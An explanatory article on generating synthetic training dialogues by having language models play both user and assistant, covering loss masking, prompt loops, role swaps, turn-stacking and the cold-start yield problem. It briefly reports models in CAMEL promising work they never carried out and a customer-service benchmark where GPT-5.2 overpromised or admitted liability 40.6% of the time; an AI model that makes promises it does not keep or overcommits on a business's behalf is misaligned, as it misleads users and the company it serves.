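# Synthetic Dialogue Data from Language Models Talking to Each Other: Quality, Diversity and the Cold-Start Problem

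## What self-play dialogue data is and why developers make it

Self-play dialogue data consists of conversations in which language models wrote both sides. Developers use it to train assistants, which are programs that converse with users, such as chatbots and customer-service agents. A language model works by continuing text, so it can write either side of a conversation. One model can write the assistant's turns while another, the simulated user, writes the user's. Some papers call the result self-talk.

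Two language models can write a customer-service dialogue by each playing one side. For example, one model might be told to play an airline's agent and given the rebooking rules, while the other is told to play a traveller with a Friday ticket and a limited budget. The traveller writes that she has to move her Friday flight to Lisbon to Sunday. The agent asks for the booking reference. She gives it and adds that she would rather not pay more than 50 euros. The agent offers a morning flight at no charge and an evening flight for 40 euros. She takes the evening flight, and the agent confirms the change and the charge. *WRIT* (2026), a method for making customer-service training data, divides the work in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus plays the agent and has access to the policy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 plays the customer from a task description and a script.

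Developers make self-play dialogue data because they often lack the conversations they need. An airline about to launch a rebooking assistant has no record of customers talking to it, which is called a cold start. The airline could pay people to write examples, but *A Survey on Recent Advances in Conversational Data Generation* (Soudani, Petcu and colleagues, 2026) describes crowdsourcing as costly, slow, hard to carry over to a new domain, and poorly suited to emerging topics and languages with few resources. Models can generate dialogues continuously and at a small fraction of the price.

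### From transcript to training examples

The booking conversation contains three assistant turns, so it yields three training examples. In each one, the input is the agent's instructions and every earlier turn from both sides, and the target is the assistant's next turn. The first example pairs the customer's opening request with the question about the booking reference, and the last pairs nearly the whole conversation with the confirmation.

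Training makes the target more probable given the input. It does so by reducing a penalty called the loss, which developers usually compute on the assistant's tokens alone:

L = −Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the t-th token of the transcript, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given everything before it. The mask mₜ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. An assistant token assigned probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one assigned 0.1 adds about 2.3. The customer's tokens add nothing to the loss, so the model uses them as context but is not trained to produce them.

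Developers differ on which assistant turns the model learns from. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes two common choices. The model can learn from every assistant turn, or only from the last one, with long conversations cut into several examples. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) documents both. One version of the model learned from every assistant turn. The other, which reasons before it answers, learned only from the final turn of each example and the reasoning for that turn. Its developers made up to five examples from each conversation, each ending at a different assistant turn.

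Developers usually mask the other side's turns, but not always. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), a model trained on 30,000 synthetic examples averaged 38.7 with the prompts masked and 39.4 with them included, a small difference from a single comparison. Developers who want a better simulated user reverse the mask and compute the loss on the user's turns, as in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

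All of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce the turns in example dialogues. It follows pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. According to Lambert, fine-tuning mainly teaches the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions. The method treats every turn the model learns to reproduce as correct, so if the assistant in the transcript misquotes the fee, the model learns to misquote it too.

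Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses. Suppose a model writes two replies to the customer who has just chosen the evening flight. One states the 40-euro charge and asks her to confirm; the other changes the ticket first and mentions the charge afterwards. A person or another model marks the first as better, and training makes the model favour it. Many developers first fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score r and estimates the chance that a judge prefers reply a to reply b as 1/(1 + e^−(rₐ − r_b)). This estimate depends only on the difference between the scores, so the preferred reply may still be bad.

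In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies or holds whole conversations with a simulated user, and training shifts it towards whatever scored highly. The score can come from a reward model, which is why the two methods overlap. Where the task allows, it can instead come from a short script that looks up the booking and checks whether the ticket is now for Sunday.

Model-written data has spread unevenly across these methods. Lambert judges that it has largely replaced human writing in supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, while the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

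### Conversations collected from people

The older answer to a cold start is the Wizard-of-Oz method, which *Taskmaster-1* (2019) traces to work by Kelley in 1984. Users believe they are talking to an automated assistant, while a hidden person controls its responses. This avoids what *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) describes as a chicken-and-egg problem. Developers need a working system before they can record people talking to it, and a weak system pushes users into simple phrasings they would not otherwise choose.

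For MultiWOZ, 1,249 crowdworkers played both roles in 10,438 written dialogues between a tourist and a clerk at an information centre. The worker playing the tourist received a goal in stages, such as finding a four-star hotel with free wifi and then a restaurant in the same area. Some goals had no match in the database, so the tourist had to change plans. The worker playing the clerk searched the database through a web form, and those entries also served as labels for what the tourist wanted. Workers selected through two trial rounds then labelled each turn by its function, such as requesting or informing. The procedure doesn't need a working assistant, but it takes a great deal of people's time, and a new domain needs new dialogues.

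Logs of real use are the other main source. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered people free access to chatbots running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for consent to publish their chats. It collected 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from roughly 200,000 internet addresses between April 2023 and May 2024. These users had their own purposes, including some that no data designer would assign. For example, at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns as toxic. Because ChatGPT wrote the replies and only the user turns are human, such logs fall about midway between MultiWOZ and self-play.

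The logs also don't represent users in general. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that the service behind WildChat was free and required no account, which may have drawn people from countries where ChatGPT is banned or people bent on testing its limits. It still rates WildChat as probably the best public dataset of its kind. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge late spikes in daily traffic in a later release, WildChat-4.8M, and used only conversations from before September 2024. The airline with no assistant can't collect logs at all.

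### What "without human annotation" means

Papers often present self-play data as needing no human annotation. Strictly, this means that no person wrote the turns, labelled them or rated the training dialogues. The process still depends on a good deal of human input. The generating model learned from text that people wrote and usually from people's feedback as well. People also write the prompts that set up the two roles, pick the seeds (the topics, goals, personas or first messages that start the dialogues and make them differ), and choose the filter, which is the rule or model used to select the dialogues to keep. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomy in a similarly limited way: the loop runs without continuing human annotation or correction, but it may still rely on teacher models, verifiers and reward models.

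An early experiment with two prompted models shows how self-play can still depend on human work. In *Bootstrapping LLM-based Task-Oriented Dialogue Agents via Self-Talk*, Ulmer, Mansimov and colleagues (2024) had a 30-billion-parameter model play a client and a 7-billion-parameter model play an agent. They filtered the roughly 9,000 resulting dialogues and trained the agent on what was left. No person wrote any of those dialogues, but the characters came from an existing dataset for a fantasy game, and the researchers edited by hand the workflows that the agent had to follow. They also annotated 50 conversations to check their automatic measure of success, which correlated with their own annotations at about 0.67.

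Some synthetic dialogues include a message written by a human. *TurnWise* (2026) builds each of its synthetic conversations on a prompt taken from WildChat and has GPT-4.1 write further user turns around it. People don't have to write the dialogues, but the topics still come from real users.

### The comparison with Go

Ulmer and colleagues drew on game-playing programs, where self-play had its best-known successes. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program that started from random play, given only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. It played against itself, and each game was scored under those rules as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. Training then made the program better at predicting the score and more likely to choose the moves that its search had favoured. In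 chess, it overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training.

Even a badly played game of Go has a correct result because the rules determine who won, but conversation has no rules that determine whether it went well. The flight example is easier to check than most because a script can confirm the new date. But no rule of conversation lets a script determine whether the explanation was clear or whether a real customer would have written those messages.

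In certain two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play will in principle reach optimal play, given enough computing power and a large enough model. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) note that this guarantee does not hold for most language tasks, because they are partly or wholly cooperative. In such tasks, two copies of a model may learn to work well with each other but not with people.

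Liao and colleagues tested this on a bargaining game in which two players divide books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Copies of GPT-3.5 played 500 games a round, and the model was then trained on the games with above-average scores, for up to ten rounds. When each player counted only its own points, the average score rose from 0.4 to 5.8 in self-play and from 0.8 to 4.9 against people. So self-play in language can work without the guarantee. But most of the gain came from reaching valid agreements more often, and the model showed little sign of bargaining more shrewdly. The score also came from the game's rules, and the researchers expect developers to need learned evaluators in real settings.

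Those evaluators make mistakes, which affect the dialogues they select. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) finds that self-play research still clusters in fields such as code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For open-ended dialogue, the researchers tested several models as judges on 150 cases designed to expose a bias toward length, formatting or tone. GPT-5.1 preferred the right response in 54% of cases on average, and in 75% when given an explicit list of criteria.

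### Quality, diversity and coverage

Judging dialogues one at a time also misses diversity and coverage, which are properties of the whole set. The quality of a single dialogue depends on whether the assistant is accurate, coherent and faithful to its instructions. Diversity is how much the dialogues differ from one another in wording, meaning or behaviour. Coverage is how much of the range of real conversations the set contains, including the rare ones.

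Suppose the airline generates 10,000 dialogues about changing a flight. In every one, the assistant applies the policy perfectly, and a polite customer who has the booking reference ready moves one ticket by two days. The quality is excellent, but there is almost no diversity. The developers then vary the destinations, personalities and phrasing, which increases diversity. If there are still no customers who have lost the reference, changed their minds after paying or written half in Portuguese, coverage remains poor, and the assistant will not encounter such customers until it is in service.

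Improving one property can reduce another. After Ulmer and colleagues trained their agent on its most successful dialogues, it completed more of its workflow, but its conversations became less diverse. They attribute this partly to the agent no longer departing from its script.

Coverage is the hardest of these to assess from a dataset alone, because it requires an outside comparison. Zhao and colleagues trained separate copies of the same small model, Llama-2 7B, on the opening user messages of different datasets, then measured how improbable the opening messages of other datasets were under each copy. A low figure suggests that the training dataset covers the other one. The copy trained on WildChat had the lowest figures on two other conversation collections, Open Assistant and ShareGPT, excluding the copies trained on those collections. Because the test used only first messages, it compares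 what people ask for at the start and doesn't measure how they react to the answer.

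## How two models are made to produce a conversation

Developers generate self-play dialogues with a program that repeatedly picks a seed, prompts two speakers, lets them answer each other until something ends the exchange, and saves the result. The approach is older than chat models. *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (Shah, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2018) describes a version at Google in which two rule-driven programs produced the dialogues and crowdworkers rewrote them in natural English. The paper calls this method Machines Talking to Machines.

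### Machines Talking to Machines

The developer of a new assistant supplied a connection to a database and a schema, which listed the details a request could contain. For cinema tickets, these were the film, theatre, date, time and number of people. The rest of the software worked for any task of this kind.

For each dialogue, the software drew a goal and a user profile at random. The goal could fix a detail, allow a choice among several values, state a preference the user would give up, or leave the detail open. Some values did not exist in the database, so some users wanted things the assistant could not provide. The profile set how much the user said at once and how readily they changed their mind.

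A user bot and a system bot then took turns, each choosing its next move from a probability distribution:

user bot: P(aⱼ | a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁, p, g)

system bot: P(aⱼ₊₁ | a₁, …, aⱼ, S, C)

Here a₁ to aⱼ are the moves so far, p and g are the user's profile and goal, S is the schema and C is the database connection. Both bots receive the conversation so far, but only the user bot has the goal and only the system bot can search the database. The dialogue ends when the user bot says goodbye or the exchange reaches a maximum length.

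The moves were labels, such as inform(date=tomorrow, time=evening), which a small grammar turned into stilted English. One user turn began "Book movie with name is Inside Out". A crowdworker who could see the whole dialogue rewrote it as "I want to buy 2 tickets for Inside Out for tomorrow." Two more workers checked that each rewritten turn kept its meaning, and the software dropped the turn if either objected. Most of the original labels therefore still applied, which saved much of the hand labelling that Wizard-of-Oz dialogues need. The whole process could take less than eight hours.

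Shah and colleagues released 3,000 such dialogues about cinema tickets and restaurant tables. Their restaurant dialogues had 0.26 distinct pairs of consecutive moves per turn, compared with 0.10 in DSTC2, an older dataset on the same subject. Part of that gap is probably due to size, since DSTC2 had nearly twice as many turns and pairs recur more often in a larger dataset. The share of dialogues with a unique overall outline was almost identical, at about 93% in their data and 92% in DSTC2.

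The bots could produce only behaviour that someone had programmed. Shah and colleagues accepted this limit, arguing that reliable coverage of the critical interactions matters more for a consumer chatbot than surprising behaviour, and that the assistant can improve after launch through contact with real users.

### The loop with language models

By 2023, a prompted language model could replace the rules, the grammar and the crowdworkers, and it could write about almost any topic without a schema. But its turns came without labels, and unless the developer connected a database, the films or flights it offered might not exist.

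In the language-model version, the seed is usually text. Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, had GPT-3.5 list 50 roles for the assistant, 50 for the user and ten tasks for every pairing, enough for 25,000 conversations. Another call made each task more specific, for example by turning "Develop a trading bot" into a bot that scans social media for opinions about a stock and trades on them. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, needed far more seeds for UltraChat, a dataset of about 1.5 million dialogues. For one part of it, they had ChatGPT list 30 broad topics, 30 to 50 subtopics for each, ten questions per subtopic and ten more based on each question. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueForge*, started from the first message of a real conversation and put its topic in the prompts to keep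 the models close to it.

Next, each side gets its own prompt. In CAMEL the two prompts are mostly alike, and both name the two roles, state the task and forbid switching roles. The simulated user must give one instruction at a time in a fixed format. The assistant must begin its answer with "Solution:" and end by asking for the next request. In other systems the assistant's prompt may contain a detailed workflow, as in the self-talk of Ulmer and colleagues, or only a general request to be helpful.

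The models then alternate. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the program has to send it the conversation again every time. If Mₜ is the set of messages up to round t, CAMEL's loop is:

Iₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ)

Sₜ₊₁ = A(Mₜ, Iₜ₊₁)

The simulated user receives the conversation so far and writes the next instruction. The assistant receives the same conversation plus that instruction and writes a solution. The program adds the instruction and solution to the conversation and repeats the process.

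Chat models are trained to write the turns labelled "assistant", which causes a problem when one has to play the user. *Open Character Training* (2025), a method for shaping an assistant's persona, swaps the labels before each turn so that the earlier turns of the model about to write are labelled "assistant" and the other side's are labelled "user".

Each model's prompt must leave out information that is private to the other speaker. In the airline example, the traveller's 50-euro limit belongs in her prompt and the rebooking rules in the agent's. If the agent could see the limit, it might offer only cheap flights before she had mentioned money, and training on that reply would teach a model to act on a fact missing from its input.

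CAMEL gives both sides the same task description, which suits partners with a shared aim. *LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) gives the persona and the goal only to the simulated user. The simulated user must put its message in double quotation marks, and the program forwards only the quoted text, so stray comments about the goal outside the quotation marks don't reach the assistant.

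Two models will keep replying for as long as the program calls them, so the program needs a way to detect when the conversation is over. In CAMEL, the simulated user writes an agreed marker once the task is done. Tamoyan and colleagues prompt the simulated user after every reply to write either a follow-up question or a stop word. Models sometimes fail to signal the end, so developers add fixed stopping rules. CAMEL stops at 40 messages, after three rounds without an instruction from the simulated user, or as soon as the assistant starts giving instructions. Zhu and colleagues relied mainly on limits of 6 or 12 turns. A turn limit is reliable but can end a dialogue before the problem is solved.

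Finally, the program stores the transcript, which is usually edited before it is used for training. Ding and colleagues removed the simulated user's thank-yous and the "You're welcome" that followed, because so much politeness looked unrealistic. *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), a method for generating medical dialogues, has a model rewrite only the turns that a checking step has flagged, and keeps a new version only if it scores higher. This takes less computation than generating the dialogue again, but later turns may still respond to the old wording.

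### Swapped roles and endless goodbyes

Li and colleagues documented four ways their conversations broke down. The assistant sometimes began giving instructions, and the simulated user carried them out. At other times the assistant repeated the user's instruction back, or promised to do something and never did it. Some pairs thanked each other or said goodbye indefinitely. In a few of these loops, the models wrote that they were stuck but kept going.

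Ding and colleagues saw the same role swap when building UltraChat. They found that when the simulated user's prompt contained only the dialogue so far, ChatGPT tended to continue as an AI assistant, the role it was trained for. They added instructions to adopt various user personalities and, in dialogues about a piece of writing, a reminder of what the user wanted. CAMEL's prompts include lines such as "Never flip roles!" for the same purpose.

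Li and colleagues advise against letting the assistant ask questions, because a question can cause the two models to swap roles. For *Baize*, another dataset of ChatGPT talking to itself, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) likewise prompted for an assistant that tries not to ask questions. However, a model trained on dialogues like these would see few examples of an assistant asking for information it needs, such as the booking reference an airline agent has to ask for.

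A fixed format makes some role swaps easy to find. *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of artificial data, searched CAMEL's messages for the words "Instruction:" and "Solution:" and counted a swap whenever the simulated user gave a solution or the assistant gave an instruction. The check takes almost no effort, but it would miss a simulated user that keeps to the format and still behaves like an assistant.

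Failure rates depend heavily on which model plays the user. Tamoyan and colleagues counted how often the simulated user answered its own question and so wrote both sides in one turn. The rate was 69% for Vicuna, a small open model, and between 5% and 6% for Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-4. But in 39% of cases GPT-4 produced several quoted messages where the program expected one, far more often than the other models did. All four models date from 2023, so the rates are a poor guide to current models.

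Even with these failures, CAMEL's conversations often led to good solutions. In 453 votes on 100 tasks, people preferred the solution from the conversation 76% of the time and a single direct answer from GPT-3.5 10% of the time. The comparison is biased towards the conversations, though, because GPT-4, a stronger model than GPT-3.5, first summarised each one into a final answer.

### Conversations between copies of one assistant

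Some developers use the loop to work on a model's principles or character, with no customer task to complete. An early example is *Self-Directed Synthetic Dialogues and Revisions* (Lambert and others, 2024), which *TurnWise* cites as a case of models talking to themselves.

*Open Character Training* builds on Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles. Its data includes 2,000 conversations between two copies of the same assistant. The system prompt states that the other speaker is an identical AI system. In half the conversations, the prompt gives the copies "complete freedom" to pursue whatever they want. In the other half, it invites the assistant to reflect on itself by talking to its copy.

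When a model talks to a copy of itself, neither side pretends to be human, so the turns don't have to resemble a real user's. But these conversations look nothing like ordinary use, and a model trained on them could learn to address ordinary users as it addresses its copy. *Open Character Training* therefore keeps an amended system prompt during fine-tuning, which again states that the user is another copy.

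### One prompt or two agents

The simplest design has one model write the whole dialogue in a single call. Xu and colleagues did this for the first version of Baize. Their template described a human and an AI assistant chatting about a question from Quora or Stack Overflow, and ChatGPT completed the transcript. They obtained 111,500 dialogues for about 100 dollars.

ChatGPT wrote shorter replies when it generated a whole conversation in a single call than when it answered one message at a time. For a later version, Xu and colleagues kept the single-call template but had ChatGPT write the assistant's replies separately. The average turn became about four times as long in the Quora dialogues and about twice as long in the Stack Overflow ones.

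Single-call dialogues also tend to run too smoothly, as do dialogues in which one person writes both sides. For part of *Taskmaster-1*, one crowdworker wrote each conversation alone, at about a sixth of the cost of a spoken dialogue between two people. In these conversations, the researchers never saw the misunderstandings that frustrated some of the spoken pairs. Workers could include errors when told to, but those conversations also followed a reasonable path.

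Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, measured how the number of turns a model writes per call affects consistency. They had models continue 300 real meetings and debates for 30 turns, and another model, o4-mini, scored the continuations for consistency from 1 to 10. The human continuations scored 5.2. GPT-4.1 scored 8.2 when it wrote one turn per call and 9.5 when it wrote all 30 in one call.

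The researchers then listed ten kinds of human lapse, such as interruptions and evasive answers, and told the model to include them about as often as they had occurred earlier in the conversation. When GPT-4.1 wrote one turn per call, it included too many lapses and its score fell to 1.3. When it wrote 30 turns per call, the instruction had almost no effect and the score was 9.3. These were mostly conversations among several people, so the figures may not carry over to assistant chats. But they suggest that a model writing many turns at once smooths out the conversation, even when told not to. Writing one turn at a time reduces that tendency but doesn't by itself produce human conversation.

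*Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two designs. It used 100 summaries of real job histories and generated four interviews from each. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote one interview from a single prompt and one as two agents taking turns. In the two-agent version, only the candidate had the job history. The single prompt stated that the interviewer knew nothing about the job history, but the model had that history in its prompt when it wrote the interviewer's questions.

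Each of the two models then compared the interviews in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. An interview won if the judge picked it as less likely to be AI-generated. The table gives the share of comparisons won, with ties counted in the total.

| Judge | Model that wrote the interview | Two agents | One prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.09 |
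| Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.08 |

Two agents did better than a single prompt in every row, by a factor of ten in the last. Some of the gap may come from the wording of the prompts, though. Both agents had instructions to pass the Turing test, keep their turns short and avoid sounding like an AI assistant, while the single prompt specified only an in-depth interview of a certain length. The judges were also language models, and De Baer and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators of dialogue only about 66% of the time. The experiment measured how human the interviews looked to these judges, but it didn't test how useful they are as training data, because no model was trained on them.

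The two-agent interviews used about six times as many tokens, because the program has to resend the conversation for every turn. De Baer and colleagues estimate the count as

n·p + (n(n − 1)/2)·a

where n is the number of turns, p the average length of an agent's prompt and a the average length of a turn. The second term grows with the square of n. With prompts of 200 tokens and turns of 40, a 16-turn interview needs about 8,000 tokens and a 32-turn interview about 26,000. So doubling the length more than triples the bill. This is also why CAMEL has a message limit.

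### User turns written independently and stacked

*TurnWise* creates conversations without a simulated user taking part. GPT-4.1 adds user messages to each real WildChat prompt. Some are paraphrases, as if the user were unhappy with the first answer and tried again, and others are related questions, as if the user were exploring the subject. The program places these messages in a sequence with the real prompt last, making two to eight user turns, and an assistant model writes the replies.

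Suppose the real prompt is "Can I move my Friday flight to Sunday?" GPT-4.1 might add "What does it cost to change a ticket?" and "What happens if I miss my flight?" Neither added message depends on the other or on the assistant's answers.

That independence prevents drift. In a live exchange, each turn builds on the last, so a small detour in the third turn shapes the fourth, and the conversation can end far from where it began. In a stacked conversation, every user turn comes directly from the real prompt, so detours do not accumulate. Stacking also avoids the compute needed to run a simulated user on a growing transcript. Because the real prompt stays at the end, any better and worse replies to it in the original dataset can still be used as a pair for preference tuning.

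In stacked conversations, the user's turns don't respond to the agent's. If the agent asks for the booking reference, the next user turn won't contain it. Nor will the user choose the evening flight after hearing the price, or point out that the agent has misread the date. A model trained on these conversations can learn to answer well with other exchanges in its context, but it gets little practice in working something out with the user over several turns.

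The researchers tested the method on Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. One set of additional training data held 10,000 stacked conversations, and another held 10,000 that mixed stacking with self-talk. In self-talk, unlike in stacking, the simulated user reacted to the assistant by amending its instructions, asking for clarification or building on what the assistant had just written.

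The main measure compares the model's answers with and without a preceding conversation. The model answers a prompt at the end of a conversation and then an equivalent prompt with no conversation before it, and GPT-4.1 picks the better reply. A score of 50 means the conversation does no harm. Before the extra training, the model scored 30.1, so its answers were usually worse in conversation. The table also reports a comparison with GPT-4's answers to the single prompts, a test of instruction following (IFEval) and a test of knowledge (MMLU).

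| Training | Self-comparison | Against GPT-4 | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, original | 30.1 | 10.0 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 42.9 | 24.1 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 41.9 | 20.7 | 72.8 | 63.2 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 42.7 | 22.2 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| Preference tuning, no multi-turn data | 35.0 | 37.4 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 stacked | 41.2 | 39.1 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
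| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk | 40.9 | 38.7 | 83.2 | 68.1 |
| + 20,000 stacked and self-talk | 44.2 | 43.4 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

With supervised fine-tuning, the stacked conversations raised the self-comparison score to 42.9 and the mixture raised it to 41.9. But the model's instruction-following score fell from 81.3 to 76.7 with the stacked conversations and to 72.8 with the mixture, and its knowledge score fell by several points. Preference tuning on the same amount of data brought smaller gains but largely avoided these losses. The researchers suspect that supervised fine-tuning depends more than preference tuning on the quality of the model that wrote the replies.

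These results don't settle whether stacking is better than self-talk. No version of the model was trained only on self-talk, each score comes from a single run, and the scores for the two sets of 10,000 differ by only one point on the main measure. The test also favors stacking because its conversations, like the stacked ones, consist of related requests that each make sense on their own. It hardly tests whether a model can follow a user who reacts to its replies.

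It is also unclear how much of the gain came from having several turns. When the researchers cut every conversation in the mixture to one user turn, the fine-tuned model still scored 40.2 on the self-comparison, against 41.9 with the full conversations, so most of that improvement came from additional chat data of any length. The longer conversations made more difference in the comparison with GPT-4, where the model scored 16.9 with the shortened data and 20.7 with the full data.

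## Starting when no dialogues exist

An assistant needs good dialogues to learn a task, but it can generate them by self-play only if it can already do the task passably. If an airline's new agent misapplies the rebooking policy in every conversation, training on those conversations will only reinforce the mistake. AlphaZero didn't have this problem because the rules gave even its first, random games a result to learn from. Two models that can't complete a rebooking never produce a successful dialogue for the developer to select.

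The agent doesn't have to be good at first, though. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same two prompts lead to a different conversation each time, and some go better than others. If a few succeed and the developer can tell which, training on those makes success more likely. The lower the success rate, the more conversations the developer has to generate to get enough training data.

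### The yield calculation

The yield, y, is the share of raw dialogues that are usable. To collect N training dialogues, a developer has to generate about N/y. At a yield of 5%, 10,000 training dialogues take 200,000 attempts. A 16-turn dialogue with short prompts uses about 8,000 tokens, according to the formula from De Baer and colleagues, so the whole run would use 1.6 billion tokens. At a yield of 0.1%, the developer needs 10 million attempts, and if the yield is zero, generating more dialogues doesn't help.

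The yield falls quickly as the number of steps in a task grows. If a rebooking has six steps and the agent gets each one right independently with probability q, the yield is q⁶.

| Chance of getting each step right | Yield over six steps | Attempts for 10,000 dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.07% | 13.7 million |
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 214,000 |
| 0.8 | 26% | 38,000 |

Real steps aren't independent, because an early mistake often makes the later steps fail. Still, the table shows why a little help with each step can so greatly reduce the sampling needed.

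No number of failed attempts can prove that the yield is exactly zero. After n failures in a row, a developer can be about 95% confident that it is below 3/n. So 300 failures are still consistent with a yield of 1%, which is workable. After 30,000 failures, the yield is probably below 0.01%, so 10,000 training dialogues would probably take at least 100 million attempts. By then it makes more sense to change how the dialogues are generated. These estimates assume that the filter identifies usable dialogues without mistakes, which is optimistic for most conversations.

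### A small agent learning from its own self-talk

Ulmer and colleagues ran into this problem with their two prompted models. Their 7-billion-parameter agent played a shopkeeper, doctor, witch, tavern owner or genie. Each character had three workflows, with four, six and seven questions. In early runs the agent followed these workflows poorly, and only 1% to 5% of the dialogues were usable.

The researchers raised the yield by turning each workflow into a graph. The nodes are the agent's questions, and the arrows between them are sample answers from the client. In one of the shopkeeper's workflows, the first node is an offer of help. If the client wants a longsword, the arrow leads to a question about what kind. If the client is just browsing, the workflow ends. After each client reply, the 30-billion-parameter model picks the closest sample answer, and the program puts the next question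 into the agent's prompt. If no sample answer fits, the program prompts the agent for any natural reply.

Ulmer and colleagues call this structured prompting. Together with better prompts in general, it raised the yield to between 5% and 20%. At that rate, producing 10,000 training dialogues would take between 50,000 and 200,000 attempts, instead of between 200,000 and a million.

But the agent no longer had to work out what to ask, because the script and the larger model did that for it. The test conversations apparently used the graph too, since the researchers suspect it caused some of the trained agent's mistakes. So the experiment measured how well the agent follows a script it receives one line at a time, and an agent without the graph might do worse.

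A program counted completed steps by comparing each of the agent's lines with the expected question using ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap by the longest series of words two texts share in the same order. The agent had to complete the steps in order, and a paraphrase with too few words in common did not count, so the program probably missed some real successes.

The researchers generated the roughly 9,000 dialogues once, then trained a separate copy of the agent on each filtered subset for one pass through the data. Each copy then held 100 new conversations. The table shows the main results, with "best" meaning the dialogues that completed the largest share of their workflow.

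| Training data | Share of dialogues kept | Completed steps | Reached an ending | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 2.15 | 26% | 0.69 |
| All dialogues | 100% | 2.22 | 29% | 0.60 |
| Random tenth | 10% | 2.15 | 24% | 0.62 |
| At least 5 steps | 8% | 2.41 | 32% | 0.63 |
| At least 6 steps | 2% | 2.11 | 22% | 0.64 |
| Best 10% | 10% | 2.37 | 30% | 0.63 |
| Best 5% | 5% | 2.54 | 36% | 0.66 |
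| Best 1% | 1% | 2.31 | 29% | 0.69 |

Training on all the dialogues barely helped, and training on a random tenth didn't help at all. Training on the best 5%, about 450 dialogues, raised the number of completed steps from 2.15 to 2.54. Training on the best 1% did worse, and Ulmer and colleagues think this is because it left only about 90 dialogues.

The gains are modest and the test was small. The score for the random tenth varied by about 0.10 over three repeats, so the rise of 0.39 for the best 5% is probably more than noise, although it is the best result among several filters. The rise in finished conversations, from 26 to 36 out of 100, could easily be due to chance.

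A higher score in the diversity column means more diversity. The score used is one minus the average ROUGE-L between pairs of dialogues with the same character, as defined in the appendix, although the main text describes it as the average itself. The drop from 0.69 to 0.60 is therefore a loss of diversity, but only in wording, because ROUGE-L compares words and not meanings.

The loss of diversity may depend more on the amount of training than on the agent keeping to its script, which is how Ulmer and colleagues explain it. Their explanation can't be complete, because the agent trained on all 9,000 dialogues lost the most diversity but hardly followed its workflow any better. The agent trained on the best 5% followed it most closely and lost much less diversity. Training on 9,000 dialogues also changes a model more than training on 90 does, and the agent trained on the best 1% still scored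 0.69 for diversity.

Nine people then rated 100 conversations, 20 from each of five versions of the agent. They rated the agent trained on the best 5% of dialogues above the others on all but one of six questions. The agent trained on dialogues that reached at least five steps had an automatic score nearly as high, but people rated it no better than the baselines, or worse, on success, keeping to the workflow and overall quality. One possible reason is that a dialogue with a four-question workflow has little or no chance of reaching five steps, so this filter would have selected mostly long workflows. A filter based on the share of the workflow completed doesn't favor long workflows in this way.

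The trained agents also made odd mistakes. One agent playing a witch asked whom to curse and how, then went back to "Good day, how can I help you?" Other failures came from pairing characters and tasks at random. Before any training, an agent playing a ghost asked the doctor for a fever remedy, then repeatedly answered questions by saying that it was a ghost and had no temperature.

If one round of training raises the yield, the next round should have more good dialogues to learn from. Ulmer and colleagues tested this only tentatively. Repeated rounds brought small improvements at first, but training became unstable when too few dialogues passed the filter. A low yield can therefore destabilize training as well as waste computing time.

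### Borrowing from a stronger model or a script

When an assistant model rarely succeeds on its own, a stronger model usually writes the assistant's turns, and the weaker model is trained on them. This works well for ordinary tasks, but even a strong model may not behave the way a particular business needs.

In *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested models on a benchmark built from real support conversations at ByteDance. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both strong models in late 2025, each scored about 71 out of 100. On a set of cases chosen for business risk, GPT-5.2 made a risky statement 40.6% of the time, such as admitting liability on the company's behalf or promising too much. A weaker assistant trained on dialogues generated by GPT-5.2 would have learned the same mistakes.

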